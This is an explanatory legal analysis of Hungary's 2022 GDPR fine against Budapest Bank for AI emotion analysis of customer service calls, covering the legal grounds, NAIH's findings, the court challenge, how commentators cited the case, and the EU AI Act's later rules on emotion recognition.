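# Hungary's Budapest Bank fine as a precedent for regulating emotion recognition AI in Europe

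## European law on emotion recognition before the fine

On 8 February 2022 Hungary's National Authority for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (NAIH) fined Budapest Bank HUF 250 million, about €650,000, for using artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate the emotions of people on its customer service calls. NAIH acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that has governed the use of personal data since May 2018. The law firm CMS lists the fine as the highest for a GDPR violation in Hungary. Lawyers and privacy scholars mostly cite it because NAIH applied a general data protection law to an AI system more than two years before the EU had a law on AI. Lewis Silkin, in *Budapest Bank Stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022), expected many more such actions to follow.

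How much of the decision was new depends on what European law already required in early 2022 and what the EU's institutions were then proposing to add.

### Emotion recognition from the voice

Emotion recognition software assigns an emotion, or a probability of one, to something measurable about a person. EPIC (2024), an American privacy organisation, described the usual process in comments to the Dutch data protection authority. The software extracts certain components from a source, such as video or sound, compares them with similar components labelled with emotions in a training set, and outputs the emotion that fits best.

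With a voice recording, the components are mostly acoustic. The software typically cuts the recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures the pitch and loudness of each. Over longer stretches it measures pace, such as syllables per second and the length of pauses. Some systems also transcribe the recording and search for words that suggest emotion. A statistical model, trained on recordings with labels like "angry" or "neutral", turns the results into a score. A customer who speaks higher, louder and faster than the speakers in the neutral recordings will probably get a high score for anger.

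That score measures how closely a voice resembles speech labelled as angry. The labels usually come from listeners who judged how a speaker sounded, or from actors told to sound angry, so the model learns how anger tends to sound to other people. Someone shouting over a bad line can match the pattern without being angry. EU legislators later wrote similar doubts into the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. In Recital 44, they mention the limited reliability of emotion recognition systems and the way emotional expression varies between cultures and even within one person.

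Two features of the analysis matter for the law. It needs only a recording, which many companies make anyway, so callers don't notice it. It can also score both the customer and the employee from one recording. *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (Global Workplace Law & Policy, 2025) gives call centre operators as an example of workers whose inner states vendors claim to detect. The EU ended up treating the analysis of customers and employees quite differently.

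### The GDPR rules at issue

The GDPR applies to personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person, though none of its articles mentions emotions or artificial intelligence. Most of its rules apply to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A recorded call from a known customer is personal data, and so is a note that the customer was probably angry, even if the note is wrong.

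A controller needs a legal ground to process such data. Article 6(1) offers six, including consent, the performance of a contract and compliance with a legal obligation. The last on the list, legitimate interest, is the most flexible because the controller does not have to ask anybody's permission, but the controller must pass a three-step test to use it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities agree on common readings of the GDPR, restated that test for AI models in December 2024 (National Law Review, *The European Data Protection Board Releases Opinion on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). First, the controller must have a legitimate interest. Second, the processing must be necessary to pursue that interest, which it is not if a less intrusive method works as well. Third, in the balancing test, the controller weighs its interest against the rights of the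 people concerned, and it cannot rely on this ground if their rights override the interest.

The balancing test depends heavily on what people can reasonably expect. Someone who phones a bank expects it to keep a record of what the two sides agreed, but would be surprised to learn that software grades the tone of the conversation. The test's weakness is that the controller applies it, long before any authority reviews the result, and a company with a commercial interest in the outcome will often decide in its own favour. The GDPR therefore puts the burden of proof on the controller, so an authority that later investigates can ask for the reasoning and reject it.

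Under the purpose limitation principle in Article 5(1)(b), a company may not reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the one for which it collected them. Article 6(4) lists factors for judging compatibility, including the link between the two purposes, the context, the nature of the data, the consequences for people and the safeguards. Keeping recordings to settle complaints and searching them for signs of anger are different purposes, so a valid legal ground for the first does not automatically cover the second.

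Articles 12 and 13 require the controller to tell people in plain language what it does with their data, including each purpose and its legal ground. If that ground is legitimate interest, the controller must also say what the interest is. Article 21 lets people object to processing based on legitimate interest for reasons to do with their own situation, and the controller must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. If the processing is for direct marketing, people can object without giving a reason and the controller must always stop. These rules partly make up for the lack of consent, because the company may start without asking only if people know about the processing and can object. Someone who has never heard of the analysis cannot object to it, so a failure to inform people usually undermines both their right to object and the company's case for relying on legitimate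 interest.

Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing likely to cause a high risk to people's rights, particularly where it uses new technology. The controller must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks and set out measures to address them. If the risk would stay high despite those measures, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the data protection authority before processing starts. Article 25, on data protection by design and by default, requires the controller to build the safeguards into the system. To support a right to object, for example, the system needs a way to exclude a person's calls from the analysis. Under Article 24, the controller must also be able to demonstrate its compliance.

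NAIH's summary of the case, which the EDPB published as *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), lists infringements of Articles 5, 6, 12, 13, 21, 24 and 25. It does not list Article 35, although NAIH used the bank's impact assessment in its reasoning.

Two other articles are missing from it, though a reader familiar with the debate about AI might have expected them. Article 9 prohibits the processing of special categories of data, such as data about health, religion or political opinions, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Emotions are not a special category, and biometric data count as one only when the controller uses them to identify someone uniquely. A bank therefore falls under Article 9 when it checks a caller's voiceprint to confirm who is speaking, but probably not when it measures the same voice to estimate anger,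 unless the result reveals something about the caller's health. This matters because legitimate interest is not among the exceptions in Article 9. If the article had applied, a company in the bank's position would in practice have needed explicit consent and could not have relied on a balancing test instead.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Software that refused a loan because the applicant sounded nervous would easily meet both conditions. A ranking that staff consult before deciding whom to phone back is much harder to bring under the article, because a person makes the decision and a phone call has little effect on the person who receives it.

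Before the fine, the GDPR restricted commercial emotion recognition through general duties. Mondaq's *Is There No New Thing Under the Sun*, a paper on AI and the practice of the EU authorities, focuses on Articles 22 and 25 and argues that, on data protection, the European Parliament's later amendments to the AI Act added nothing to what the GDPR already required. That seems right for the duties to inform people and to design systems carefully, but it is less convincing for prohibitions, because the general duties do not rule out any technology in advance. A company with a better balancing test and a working opt-out might have lawfully kept running the same software as Budapest Bank.

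### The Commission's proposal of April 2021

The European Commission published its proposal for an AI Act on 21 April 2021, about ten months before the fine. Library of Congress' *European Union* (2021) summarised the proposal as a scale of risk, with complete prohibition for certain harmful practices, mandatory requirements for high-risk systems, and transparency rules or voluntary codes for lower-risk systems. The proposal placed emotion recognition on the two lower levels and did not prohibit it. The four practices prohibited in Article 5 were subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live remote biometric identification by the police in public places.

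The Commission's proposal classed as high-risk the systems that police, migration, asylum and border authorities would use to detect a person's emotional state, grouping them with polygraphs. Their providers would have had to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. For emotion recognition anywhere else, Article 52(2) required only that the organisation using the system (the "user" in the proposal, the "deployer" in the final Act) tell the people exposed to it that it was in operation.

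The proposal also classed systems for monitoring or evaluating workers as high-risk, whatever technique they used. That category would have covered software that scored call centre staff on how friendly they sounded, but not software that scored customers.

For a bank analysing its customers, the proposal would have added almost nothing to existing law. It defined an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, and biometric data as a kind of personal data. Any company subject to the new duty to inform was therefore already subject to the more detailed one in the GDPR. The definition also left a gap because, like the GDPR, the proposal counted data as biometric only if they allow or confirm the unique identification of a person. A vendor could have argued that average pitch and speaking rate identify nobody, so its product was not legally an emotion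 recognition system and needed no notice.

Rights organisations criticised this part of the bill early. Access Now's *Submission to the European Commission's Consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) listed the inadequate treatment of emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and "AI polygraph" applications first among six problems. Marda and Jakubowska, writing for ARTICLE 19 and European Digital Rights (EDRi), objected that the bill largely classed emotion recognition as low or minimal risk and required only that people be told about it. They mistakenly wrote that this duty fell on developers, when Article 52(2) placed it on users, but they were right about how little the bill required for commercial uses.

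The European Commission demanded little partly because it wanted to confine the costly requirements to systems whose risks had already materialised or were likely to do so soon. According to its explanatory memorandum, its consultation drew 1,215 responses, and most respondents explicitly favoured a risk-based approach. The Commission also relied on other laws. It explained the narrow scope of the bans on manipulation by pointing to data protection and consumer law, which it said protected adults against other manipulative practices. Under Recital 41 of the proposal, classifying an emotion recognition system as high-risk would not make it lawful under data protection law, and the new law would not supply a legal ground for processing personal data. Customers whose voices a company analysed would therefore still have depended on the GDPR and on authorities willing to enforce it.

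### Joint Opinion 5/2021

The day after publishing its proposal, the Commission asked for the views of the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions and advises on EU legislation. They replied on 18 June 2021 and went much further than the Commission on emotion recognition. *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) called the use of AI to infer a person's emotions "highly undesirable" and asked the legislature to prohibit it. It would have allowed exceptions for well-specified health or research purposes, such as use with patients for whom emotion recognition is important. These exceptions would have required safeguards and compliance with the rest of data protection law, and would not have covered customer service.

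The two bodies also wanted bans on the automated recognition of human features, including voices, in publicly accessible spaces, and on using biometric data to sort people by ethnicity, gender, or political or sexual orientation. They wanted to prohibit social scoring by private companies as well as public authorities. Of all the bans they requested, only the one on inferring emotions would clearly have applied to a bank's phone line, which is not a public space.

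The EDPB and EDPS gave little argument for that ban. Their paragraph on emotions states a conclusion and its exceptions but no reasons, so a reader has to infer the reasoning from the surrounding paragraphs. There they wrote that intrusive forms of AI, especially those that may affect human dignity, should be prohibited rather than classed as high-risk. They saw an injury to dignity when a computer classifies people by their future behaviour regardless of their free will, though they were discussing predictions of crime. They also objected to systems without proven scientific validity, giving the polygraph as an example and citing the same entries in the high-risk list that covered the detection of emotional states. These points support a decent case that emotion recognition is intrusive, treats a person as an object to be read, and may not work. But the two bodies did not make this case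 themselves, and they did not explain why a bank's ranking of annoyed customers should be treated the same way as a lie detector at a border.

Other passages of the opinion bear more directly on what NAIH was about to do. The EDPB and EDPS noted that the controller under the GDPR will usually be the organisation using an AI system rather than its maker. They insisted that this organisation should carry out its own impact assessment under Article 35, even if the maker's initial assessment had not rated the system as high-risk. They criticised the bill for not mentioning the people affected by AI systems and urged the legislature to give them rights and remedies. They also noted that data protection authorities were already enforcing the GDPR against AI systems that involve personal data.

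The Commission has to seek advice on bills that affect data protection, but neither it nor the Parliament and the Council, which pass the law, has to follow that advice. The two bodies also described their opinion as a preliminary analysis. The legislature eventually accepted part of it. *Sistemi UI za biometrično kategorizacijo in prepoznavanje čustev*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, describes emotion recognition under the final rule as high-risk, and prohibited in the workplace and in education.

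The opinion was also advice about a future law, and its request for a new ban implies that existing law did not contain one. It is therefore poor evidence of what the GDPR required of Budapest Bank. Because NAIH belongs to the EDPB, the opinion is still fair evidence of how Europe's data protection authorities regarded the technology while the case was under way. When NAIH decided the case, the AI Act was still a bill, so NAIH had to apply the GDPR.

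## What NAIH decided in the Budapest Bank case in February 2022

According to the EDPB's summary, NAIH learned while working on another case that Budapest Bank used software to analyse its customer service calls automatically. Because the bank's privacy information did not make this clear, NAIH opened an investigation on its own initiative in 2021. Lewis Silkin says the investigation began in September 2021 and covered the period from May 2018, when the GDPR took effect. The bank had introduced the software on 26 May 2017, according to NAIH's *Report on its activities in 2023* (2024).

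### The bank's system

The bank recorded every customer service call. Each night the software searched the new recordings for keywords from a fixed list and estimated the speakers' emotional state. According to NAIH's *Annual report 2021*, the software stored the results with each call, and staff could replay the calls inside the program for 45 days. The software then ranked the calls by its estimate of how likely the customer was to be dissatisfied or angry. Senior employees used the ranking to decide whom customer service should phone back. Customers could get one of these calls without knowing that software had helped select them.

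The software also analysed the voices of bank staff on the recordings. The bank used the results to rate its call handlers' work, according to CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI*.

The bank told NAIH that it wanted to make its staff more efficient, prevent complaints by phoning customers first, shorten calls, reduce the number of incorrect transactions, serve customers efficiently and support its internal controls. These purposes mix customer service with supervision of employees, and NAIH later held that against the bank.

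The bank also argued that the software ran in a closed system and stored nothing that could identify an individual. If that had been true, the GDPR would not have applied. NAIH rejected the argument because the system stored employees' names, callers had to identify themselves in every call, and the software linked its results to a call identifier and a phone number. The argument was weak from the start, since the bank had to know who the unhappy customers were to phone them back.

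NAIH's reasons for calling the software artificial intelligence were weaker. It relied on the developer's websites, which described a program that could automatically evaluate calls using predefined rules, but plenty of ordinary software does that. The label mattered little, because the bank's own impact assessment also described the system as AI and the GDPR covers automated processing whatever the technique. At NAIH's 2023 conference for data protection officers, one of its experts used the Budapest Bank and ChatGPT cases to show how hard AI is to define.

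### The findings

NAIH found that the bank had infringed eleven provisions of the GDPR, which fall into five groups.

| Finding | GDPR provisions |
|---|---|
| The bank had no valid legal ground for the analysis | Articles 5(1)(a), 6(1) and 6(4) |
| It did not respect the limits on using data for new purposes | Article 5(1)(b) |
| It did not properly inform the people on the calls | Articles 12(1) and 13 |
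| It gave them no way to object | Articles 21(1) and 21(2) |
| Its safeguards existed only on paper | Articles 24(1), 25(1) and 25(2) |

Most of NAIH's reasoning starts from what the bank didn't tell its customers. At the start of a call, the bank didn't say that software would analyse their voices and estimate their emotions, or that it might phone them back as a result. The privacy notice for phone customers was worded only in general terms. According to NAIH's annual report for 2021, the notice gave quality control and the prevention of complaints as purposes, but according to its report on 2023, even those were missing. In both accounts, the notice left out the bank's aim of improving its internal efficiency. Even a mention of quality control would have told customers very little, since most people would take it to mean that a supervisor sometimes listens to a call.

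Callers could not object either, because the system had no technical means of handling an objection. The bank knew this and confirmed to NAIH that for years it had provided neither proper information nor a right to object, having decided that it could not solve the problem. Over the same period, it stated in both its privacy notice and its balancing test that it fully guaranteed people's rights. This is probably the most damaging fact in the case, because it rules out the excuse that the bank had misunderstood a new area of law.

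NAIH also considered timing. People needed to know about the processing beforehand, because a right to object is of little use once the processing is over, particularly if it is brief or happens only once. The analysis ran every night, so a customer who learned of it a week after a call could no longer prevent that call from being analysed.

The finding that the bank breached Article 21(2) is slightly surprising, because that paragraph concerns direct marketing and the bank had presented its calls as customer service. NAIH apparently considered calls made to keep customers at least partly marketing.

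The bank relied on legitimate interest as its legal ground. It named two interests, keeping its customers and running its internal operations more efficiently, but treated these very different aims as one in its balancing test. The test established only that the bank needed the analysis to achieve its aims. The bank did not examine whether the analysis was proportionate or what it meant for the people on the calls. It also could not show that it had seriously considered alternatives. An obvious one was to ask customers at the end of the call whether they were satisfied.

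Because the test was invalid, the bank could not rely on legitimate interest, and NAIH found no other ground that applied. Consent did not apply because people cannot consent to something they do not know about. NAIH added that a company may not rely on legitimate interest merely because no other ground fits.

None of this reasoning depends on AI. The same annual report describes a car importer that emailed satisfaction questionnaires to people who had taken their cars in for a service. Like the bank, the importer relied on legitimate interest, and NAIH held in both cases that this required properly informing customers and giving them effective rights. NAIH fined the importer HUF 5 million, a fiftieth of the bank's fine. The two cases suggest that NAIH considered the bank's infringement more serious because of the technology, but that an ordinary failure to inform people was enough to make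 the processing unlawful.

The evidence that the technology was risky came largely from the bank. Its impact assessment rated the processing as high-risk, partly because the software could profile or score people and the processing could have legal effects on them. Yet neither the impact assessment nor the balancing test contained a real measure to reduce the risk. Both relied on informing people and giving them the right to object, and the bank knew it was doing neither. NAIH said that producing a document does not by itself fulfil a controller's obligations. For new and high-risk technology, it regards working safeguards and regular, substantive reviews as the minimum.

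NAIH also doubted the software's accuracy. DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case resulting in a record GDPR* (2022), a law firm's commentary on the full decision, reports that NAIH stressed that the software was poor at predicting customers' emotions. The summary on the EDPB's website is more cautious and says that the results of AI are difficult to confirm and may be biased. DLA Piper gives no error rate, and NAIH did not find a breach of the GDPR's accuracy principle, Article 5(1)(d). The doubts therefore seem to have counted in the weighing of interests rather than as a separate infringement. Accuracy is relevant to that weighing because software that often mistakes a loud voice for an angry one is less useful to the bank but just as intrusive for the caller.

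DLA Piper also reports that NAIH considered that AI may assess people's emotional state only in rare situations where the benefits outweigh the possible harm, such as certain cases of patient treatment. This goes further than the findings on information and objection, because a bank could not meet this condition just by improving its privacy notice.

The exception closely resembles the one for health care in Joint Opinion 5/2021. The opinion was less than eight months old when NAIH decided the case, so it may well have influenced the decision. But neither DLA Piper nor the summary on the EDPB's website mentions the opinion, and the link remains unconfirmed.

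NAIH treated employees separately from customers. Call handlers depend on the bank for their income and cannot easily refuse to let it analyse their voices, whereas customers can switch banks. NAIH criticised the bank for failing to show that it had properly considered whether employees could object. It required a specific balancing test for the different ways the bank used employees' data, which had to address the vulnerability created by their dependence and set out internal safeguards. The bank also had to tell employees the criteria it used to assess them and the possible consequences. Without this information, a call handler might not know that a poor rating came from the software classifying their voice as flat.

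### The order and the fine

NAIH ordered the bank to bring its practice into line with the GDPR within 60 days. It told the bank "not to analyse emotions" when it analysed recordings, and to guarantee people's rights, particularly the rights to information and to object. For employees, the bank had to limit the processing to what was necessary and suitable for its purposes. According to the summary on the EDPB's website, the bank had to stop processing its clients' emotional state and could continue the data processing only by making it compliant.

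The second version could just about mean that the bank could resume analysing emotions once its paperwork was in order. The first leaves little room for that reading, because it removes emotions from the analysis and allows the rest, such as the keyword search, to continue under conditions. The first version also fits better with NAIH's view that emotion analysis is justified only in rare cases. A better balancing test might have justified the keyword search, but probably not the emotion analysis.

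NAIH fined Budapest Bank HUF 250 million, or roughly €650,000. Published conversions range from €634,000 in *Budapest Bank Zrt*, an entry in GDPR Enforcement Tracker's database of GDPR fines, to about €700,000 at Lewis Silkin. The fine was very large by Hungarian standards. In 2021, NAIH had imposed data protection fines in 36 cases, and this fine was more than three and a half times their total of HUF 68.1 million. NAIH named the case and its inquiry into the Pegasus spyware as its two most significant data protection cases of 2021.

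The fine was moderate by European standards, ranking 216th of 3,051 in the GDPR Enforcement Tracker. The tracker lists it under insufficient legal basis for data processing, a category that is not specific to AI.

### What NAIH left undecided

NAIH objected to Budapest Bank's particular use of AI with the safeguards it had in place. CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Hungary* (2025) points out that NAIH did not hold that using AI is unlawful in itself. Two further questions, about automated decisions and special categories of data, also limit how widely the decision applies.

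NAIH found that the bank was profiling people, because the software used keywords and emotions to pick out dissatisfied customers for a call. It could not establish that Article 22(1) on solely automated decisions applied, probably because employees made the final choice. Some commentators go further than NAIH and describe the case as one about automated decision-making.

How much the employees decided is less clear. The bank said that senior staff picked calls at random from the list the software proposed. If so, the software determined who was on the list and the employees contributed fairly little. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An authority assessing a similar ranking today would have to consider that ruling, but it would still need to find that the ranking had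 a legal or similarly significant effect on someone.

NAIH described the data as sensitive but decided that they did not belong to the special categories in Article 9. It therefore did not treat the voice data as biometric data under that article, and the bank could in principle still rely on legitimate interest. As a result, the decision offers little guidance on a system that both recognises callers by their voices and estimates how they feel.

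### The court case

The bank challenged the decision in court. NAIH discusses the lawsuit in the litigation chapter of its report on 2023. It calls the bank only "the Petitioner", but the system and the fine match those in the Budapest Bank case. The outcome of the lawsuit is less clear.

Liber and Bereczki (2025), Hungarian practitioners writing in the practitioner guide *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, state plainly that a court later upheld the decision, but they name no court, date or case number. In the same year, the law firm CMS wrote that companies had appealed against the decisions with Hungary's highest fines, "and quite successfully too". This seems to contradict Liber and Bereczki, but CMS was describing the highest fines as a group and gave no result for Budapest Bank. CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Hungary* (2026) omits this remark and still lists the bank's fine at its full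 amount as the highest in the country. The firm would probably not do that if it knew that a court had annulled the fine.

NAIH's general record in court weakly supports the same conclusion. According to NAIH's *Report on its activities in 2024* (2025), it won 22 of the 34 lawsuits that closed in 2022 and 35 of the 47 that closed in 2023, about 70% in total. Companies that face a record fine probably fight harder than most, so the bank's chances may have been better than that figure suggests.

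The fine probably stood, but this can't be confirmed without an identifiable judgment. It would also matter which court ruled, because a higher court can overturn a ruling. In a case about the electricity company Budapesti Elektromos Művek, a Budapest court annulled a NAIH decision, and the Curia, Hungary's supreme court, then set that judgment aside and sent the case back. The word "upheld" also doesn't show which parts of NAIH's reasoning the judges accepted. They could have confirmed the fine because the bank failed to inform its customers, without considering whether emotion analysis should be used in customer service.

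## How the decision has been cited as GDPR enforcement against AI since 2022

The Budapest Bank decision is not a precedent in the strict sense of a ruling that later decision-makers must follow. Each EU country has its own independent data protection authority, and none has to accept another's reading of the GDPR. An authority in Spain or Finland could investigate the same software and clear it without mentioning NAIH.

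Rulings that apply across borders come from the Court of Justice, which interprets the GDPR for the whole EU when a national court refers a question to it, and from the EDPB, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities and can settle disputes between them over cross-border cases. The EDPB lists the bank's case as a national one. In a cross-border case, NAIH would have had to show its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, and they could have objected. They had no such chance here, so their silence doesn't show that they agreed. The EDPB posted the summary at NAIH's request, with a note that it was neither an official EDPB communication nor an endorsement. Readers who find the case on the EDPB's website could easily miss that note.

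Another NAIH fine had much more legal effect than the bank's. According to Liber and Bereczki, NAIH fined the telecoms company Digi €250,000 over a data breach because Digi had ignored a known weakness in its website for years. Digi challenged the fine, and in October 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that a company may reuse personal data for tests and error correction only if this is compatible with the purpose it collected them for, and may not keep the data longer than necessary. Authorities and courts across the EU must follow that interpretation. NAIH later cut Digi's fine to about €208,000, less than a third of the bank's. Liber and Bereczki mention no referral to the Court of Justice in the bank's case.

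Other authorities are therefore not bound by the Budapest Bank decision, but they may adopt NAIH's reasoning if they find it convincing. Lawyers may also cite the decision as a sign of what regulators are likely to do. Its value for both purposes depends on what NAIH decided, and the people who cite it disagree about that.

### The Future of Privacy Forum's use of the case

The broadest claim appeared in *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, which the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, launched on 17 May 2022. The report draws on more than 70 court judgments, decisions by authorities and official guidance documents. NAIH's decision came out in the week the Forum was finishing the report, so it appears in the *Conclusion* as confirmation of what the other cases had suggested.

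Article 22 of the GDPR covers solely automated decisions, so a company might avoid it by leaving the last step to an employee. The Forum argued that the rest of the GDPR still applies if the system processes personal data. Budapest Bank was a good example because NAIH concluded early on that "no direct decision-making is made" with the software and did not pursue Article 22, but still found enough other infringements for a record fine.

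The decision fully supports being cited as GDPR enforcement against AI. It was hardly surprising legally, because the GDPR's general duties have never exempted software that only advises. The case was mainly useful for showing that an authority would enforce those duties against a new kind of system.

Other cases in the *Conclusion* show that the legality of a technology can depend heavily on the setting. Authorities had found live facial recognition in schools unlawful, mainly because pupils could not freely consent to it. One authority had allowed the same technology at a football stadium without consent, citing substantial public interest and requiring safeguards. An authority that accepts NAIH's reasoning about a bank's phone line could therefore still allow emotion recognition in another setting.

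The Future of Privacy Forum's later post, *GDPR and the AI Act interplay*, says that the Commission left commercial emotion recognition off its list of high-risk systems "in spite of" NAIH's decision, and suggests that such cases might foreshadow a longer list. The Commission could not have taken the decision into account, because it had published its list ten months before the fine. The suggestion is also somewhat at odds with the earlier report, which called for new legislation only where existing law had clear gaps, since it is not obvious that there is a gap if the GDPR was enough to stop the bank.

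### What law firms told their clients

Most of the commentary came from law firms, much of it within months. William Fry's *Hungarian Data Protection Authority issues Largest Fine to date to a Bank* advised organisations to consider people's rights at the outset, to be open about their use of AI and able to justify it, and to keep records that prove compliance. A summary on the EDPB's website helped spread word of the case. SCL's *Hungarian data protection authority issues EUR 650,000 fine over data processing* (2022), a notice for technology lawyers, repeated most of the summary four days after it appeared.

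DLA Piper gave the most practical advice. A company should test an AI system in stages with its supplier, starting with non-personal data, and monitor its results and its effects on people after introducing it. If the results are poor, the company should halt and recalibrate the system. NAIH did not fine the bank for skipping a trial, so some of this advice goes beyond the infringements, but it is a sensible response to NAIH's doubts about the software's accuracy. The first stage would be difficult for voice analysis because tests on synthetic speech would show little about how the software handles real customers.

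These firms write for companies that want to use AI, so they look for faults that a client can fix. That may explain a small but important difference in wording. CMS wrote that NAIH "did not rule" the AI analysis of recorded calls unlawful, while William Fry wrote that NAIH found the analysis was not in itself unlawful. CMS's wording is more accurate, because not ruling a practice unlawful is different from approving it.

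The reassurance is sound for AI in general, but much less so for emotion analysis, which NAIH told the bank to stop. A client told only that the bank's paperwork was deficient might conclude that better paperwork would have let the bank keep using the whole system.

### Did NAIH require consent?

Other commentators took the decision to be much stricter. Kozma and Almasy (2022) were among the first lawyers to describe the case in English. Their *Record GDPR fine by the Hungarian Data Protection Authority*, also published on DLA Piper's blog Technology's Legal Edge, reports that NAIH had emphasised that only freely given, informed consent could justify voice analysis based on emotions. CMS wrote more cautiously that NAIH had "hinted" at this. The news service MLex, whose headline called NAIH an antitrust watchdog, went furthest. Its *Hungarian bank fined 670,000 euros for AI analysis of phone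 calls* (2022) presented the case as a breach of the GDPR's strict obligations on consent.

MLex's claim that NAIH found the customers' consent defective is wrong. The bank relied on legitimate interest and never claimed to have consent. Article 7, which sets the conditions for valid consent, is not among the provisions NAIH found the bank had infringed.

Kozma and Almasy's reading is harder to assess. They worked from the account in NAIH's annual report, before NAIH published the full decision. DLA Piper's later post on the full text does not mention consent and instead reports that the benefits must outweigh the possible harm, which they rarely do. A bank might get valid consent from a customer and still fail to show any benefit comparable to treating a patient.

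The infringements also fit poorly with a rule that consent is the only valid legal ground. NAIH examined the bank's balancing test in detail, which would have been unnecessary if no balancing test could ever succeed. It also found a breach of Article 21(1), which gives people the right to object to processing based on legitimate interest or a public task. People who have consented can withdraw their consent instead. These findings show that the result did not depend on the remark about consent. They do not prove that another company could rely on legitimate interest, because NAIH may simply have been judging the bank by the legal ground it had chosen.

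Lawyers in common-law countries call such a remark *obiter dictum*, a comment made in passing that later courts may consider but need not follow. A Hungarian company should still take it seriously, because it suggests how NAIH would react to a second bank with a better balancing test. Valid consent would also be hard to get. Callers would have to be able to refuse and still receive service. Call handlers would have to consent too, because their voices are on the same recording, and employees can rarely give their employer free consent.

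Liber and Bereczki emphasise proportionality, writing that NAIH found it disproportionate to apply sentiment analysis to every incoming call, given the risks to people's fundamental rights. This is closer to the reasoning behind the fine, since the bank's failure to examine proportionality was a main reason NAIH rejected its balancing test. Their account leaves open whether a narrower system, such as one analysing a small sample of calls, would have been acceptable.

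### Was it a case about automated decisions?

The law firm Lewis Silkin described the fine as a penalty for automated decision-making and profiling. According to the firm, NAIH held that the software made automated decisions with a significant effect on customers, even though an employee reviewed the calls, because it was enough that the software contributed to the outcome. The firm called this conclusion questionable because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

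The passage that the Future of Privacy Forum quotes and the list of infringements both suggest that NAIH did not apply Article 22 in this way. If it had, the criticism would be fair. The confusion most likely arose because NAIH found that the bank was profiling its customers. Lawyers often discuss profiling and automated decisions together, although a company can easily profile people without making automated decisions about them.

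NAIH's own presentation of the case may have encouraged the association. According to NAIH's *Report on its activities in 2022* (2023), Dániel Eszteri, a head of department at NAIH, presented the decision's key findings at the authority's annual conference for data protection officers on 8 December 2022. His talk also covered machine learning, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions and profiling, and the difficulty of explaining "black box" systems. Liber and Bereczki likewise cite the case as a warning about AI, especially where it involves automated decision-making and profiling.

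If Article 22 applies, people can generally demand human intervention and contest the decision. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the GDPR does not require companies to offer this otherwise. A bank that followed Lewis Silkin's account might set up an appeals procedure for customers the software had not selected for a phone call, though NAIH's decision does not require one.

The duty to explain a system's logic is less settled. The GDPR expressly requires an explanation for decisions under Article 22, but the Forum's *Conclusion* reports that some authorities had begun to demand one for other profiling too. DLA Piper's advice to describe an AI system's logic in the privacy policy is therefore prudent, even if the decision does not require it in every case.

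NAIH's brief treatment of Article 22 may be the part of its decision that other authorities are least likely to copy. The Forum's post cites a Portuguese decision against a university that used software to monitor students during exams. According to the post, giving a human the final say does not necessarily take a system outside Article 22, and the people deciding also need clear instructions or training on when to follow the software's recommendations. Budapest Bank's employees also had the final say, but they worked from a list the software had already ranked. Even so, a phone call may affect a customer too little for Article 22 to apply.

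### Enforcement since 2022

Regulators had taken action over AI before this fine, which Lewis Silkin counted as the first of a long series it forecast. The Forum's report already covered several actions against the facial recognition company Clearview AI and two Italian cases, in which the authority had fined the delivery companies Deliveroo and Foodinho for failing to check the accuracy of automated decisions about their riders. The Hungarian case differed from these because it concerned emotions.

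Judged by large fines, the rest of the forecast has held up poorly in Hungary. In May 2026, CMS still listed the Budapest Bank fine as the country's highest under the GDPR, and the GDPR Enforcement Tracker ranks it first of 75 Hungarian fines. All the fines NAIH imposed in 2025 came to HUF 98 million, about two-fifths of the Budapest Bank fine. CMS's overview mentions no second Hungarian case on emotion recognition, although it notes that most of NAIH's decisions are not public. The overview covers only Hungary, so it does not show how authorities elsewhere have treated the technology.

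NAIH has continued to examine how banks use AI. Its *Report on its activities in 2025* (2026) describes a review of the Hungarian banking sector, in which NAIH asked what banks use AI for, which personal data their systems process and how they ensure that the processing is lawful. NAIH published the results and the best practices it had found at the end of 2025. According to CMS, the review focused on the sources of training data, checks on the accuracy of models, the removal or masking of people's identities, and controls against "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use without their employer's approval.

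CMS's list does not include emotion recognition, but accuracy was one of NAIH's concerns in the Budapest Bank case. Neither CMS nor NAIH, in the introduction to its report, says that the earlier case prompted the review. NAIH came across Budapest Bank's software by chance, whereas a sector-wide review can find such a system without luck and lets other banks correct their practice before NAIH considers a fine. NAIH expects to carry out another large review in 2026, into data processing that affects many millions of people.

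## The AI Act's rules on emotion recognition, applied to the bank's system

A bank that ran Budapest Bank's software today would have to comply with the AI Act as well as the GDPR. The AI Act prohibits estimating call handlers' emotions from their voices. It allows the same analysis of customers, subject to requirements, most of which don't apply until December 2027.

### From the proposal to the final Act

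The European Commission's 2021 proposal did not ban emotion recognition. The EDPB and the EDPS asked for a ban with exceptions only for health and research. In amendments adopted on 14 June 2023, the European Parliament proposed banning emotion recognition in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education, and classifying it as high-risk elsewhere.

The EDPS repeated the call for a near-total ban while Parliament and the Council were negotiating the final text. It issued Opinion 44/2023 on its own initiative on 23 October 2023, according to JD Supra's *EDPS issue final own initiative opinion*. In it, the EDPS argued that high-risk status was not enough for uses that pose unacceptable risks to fundamental rights.

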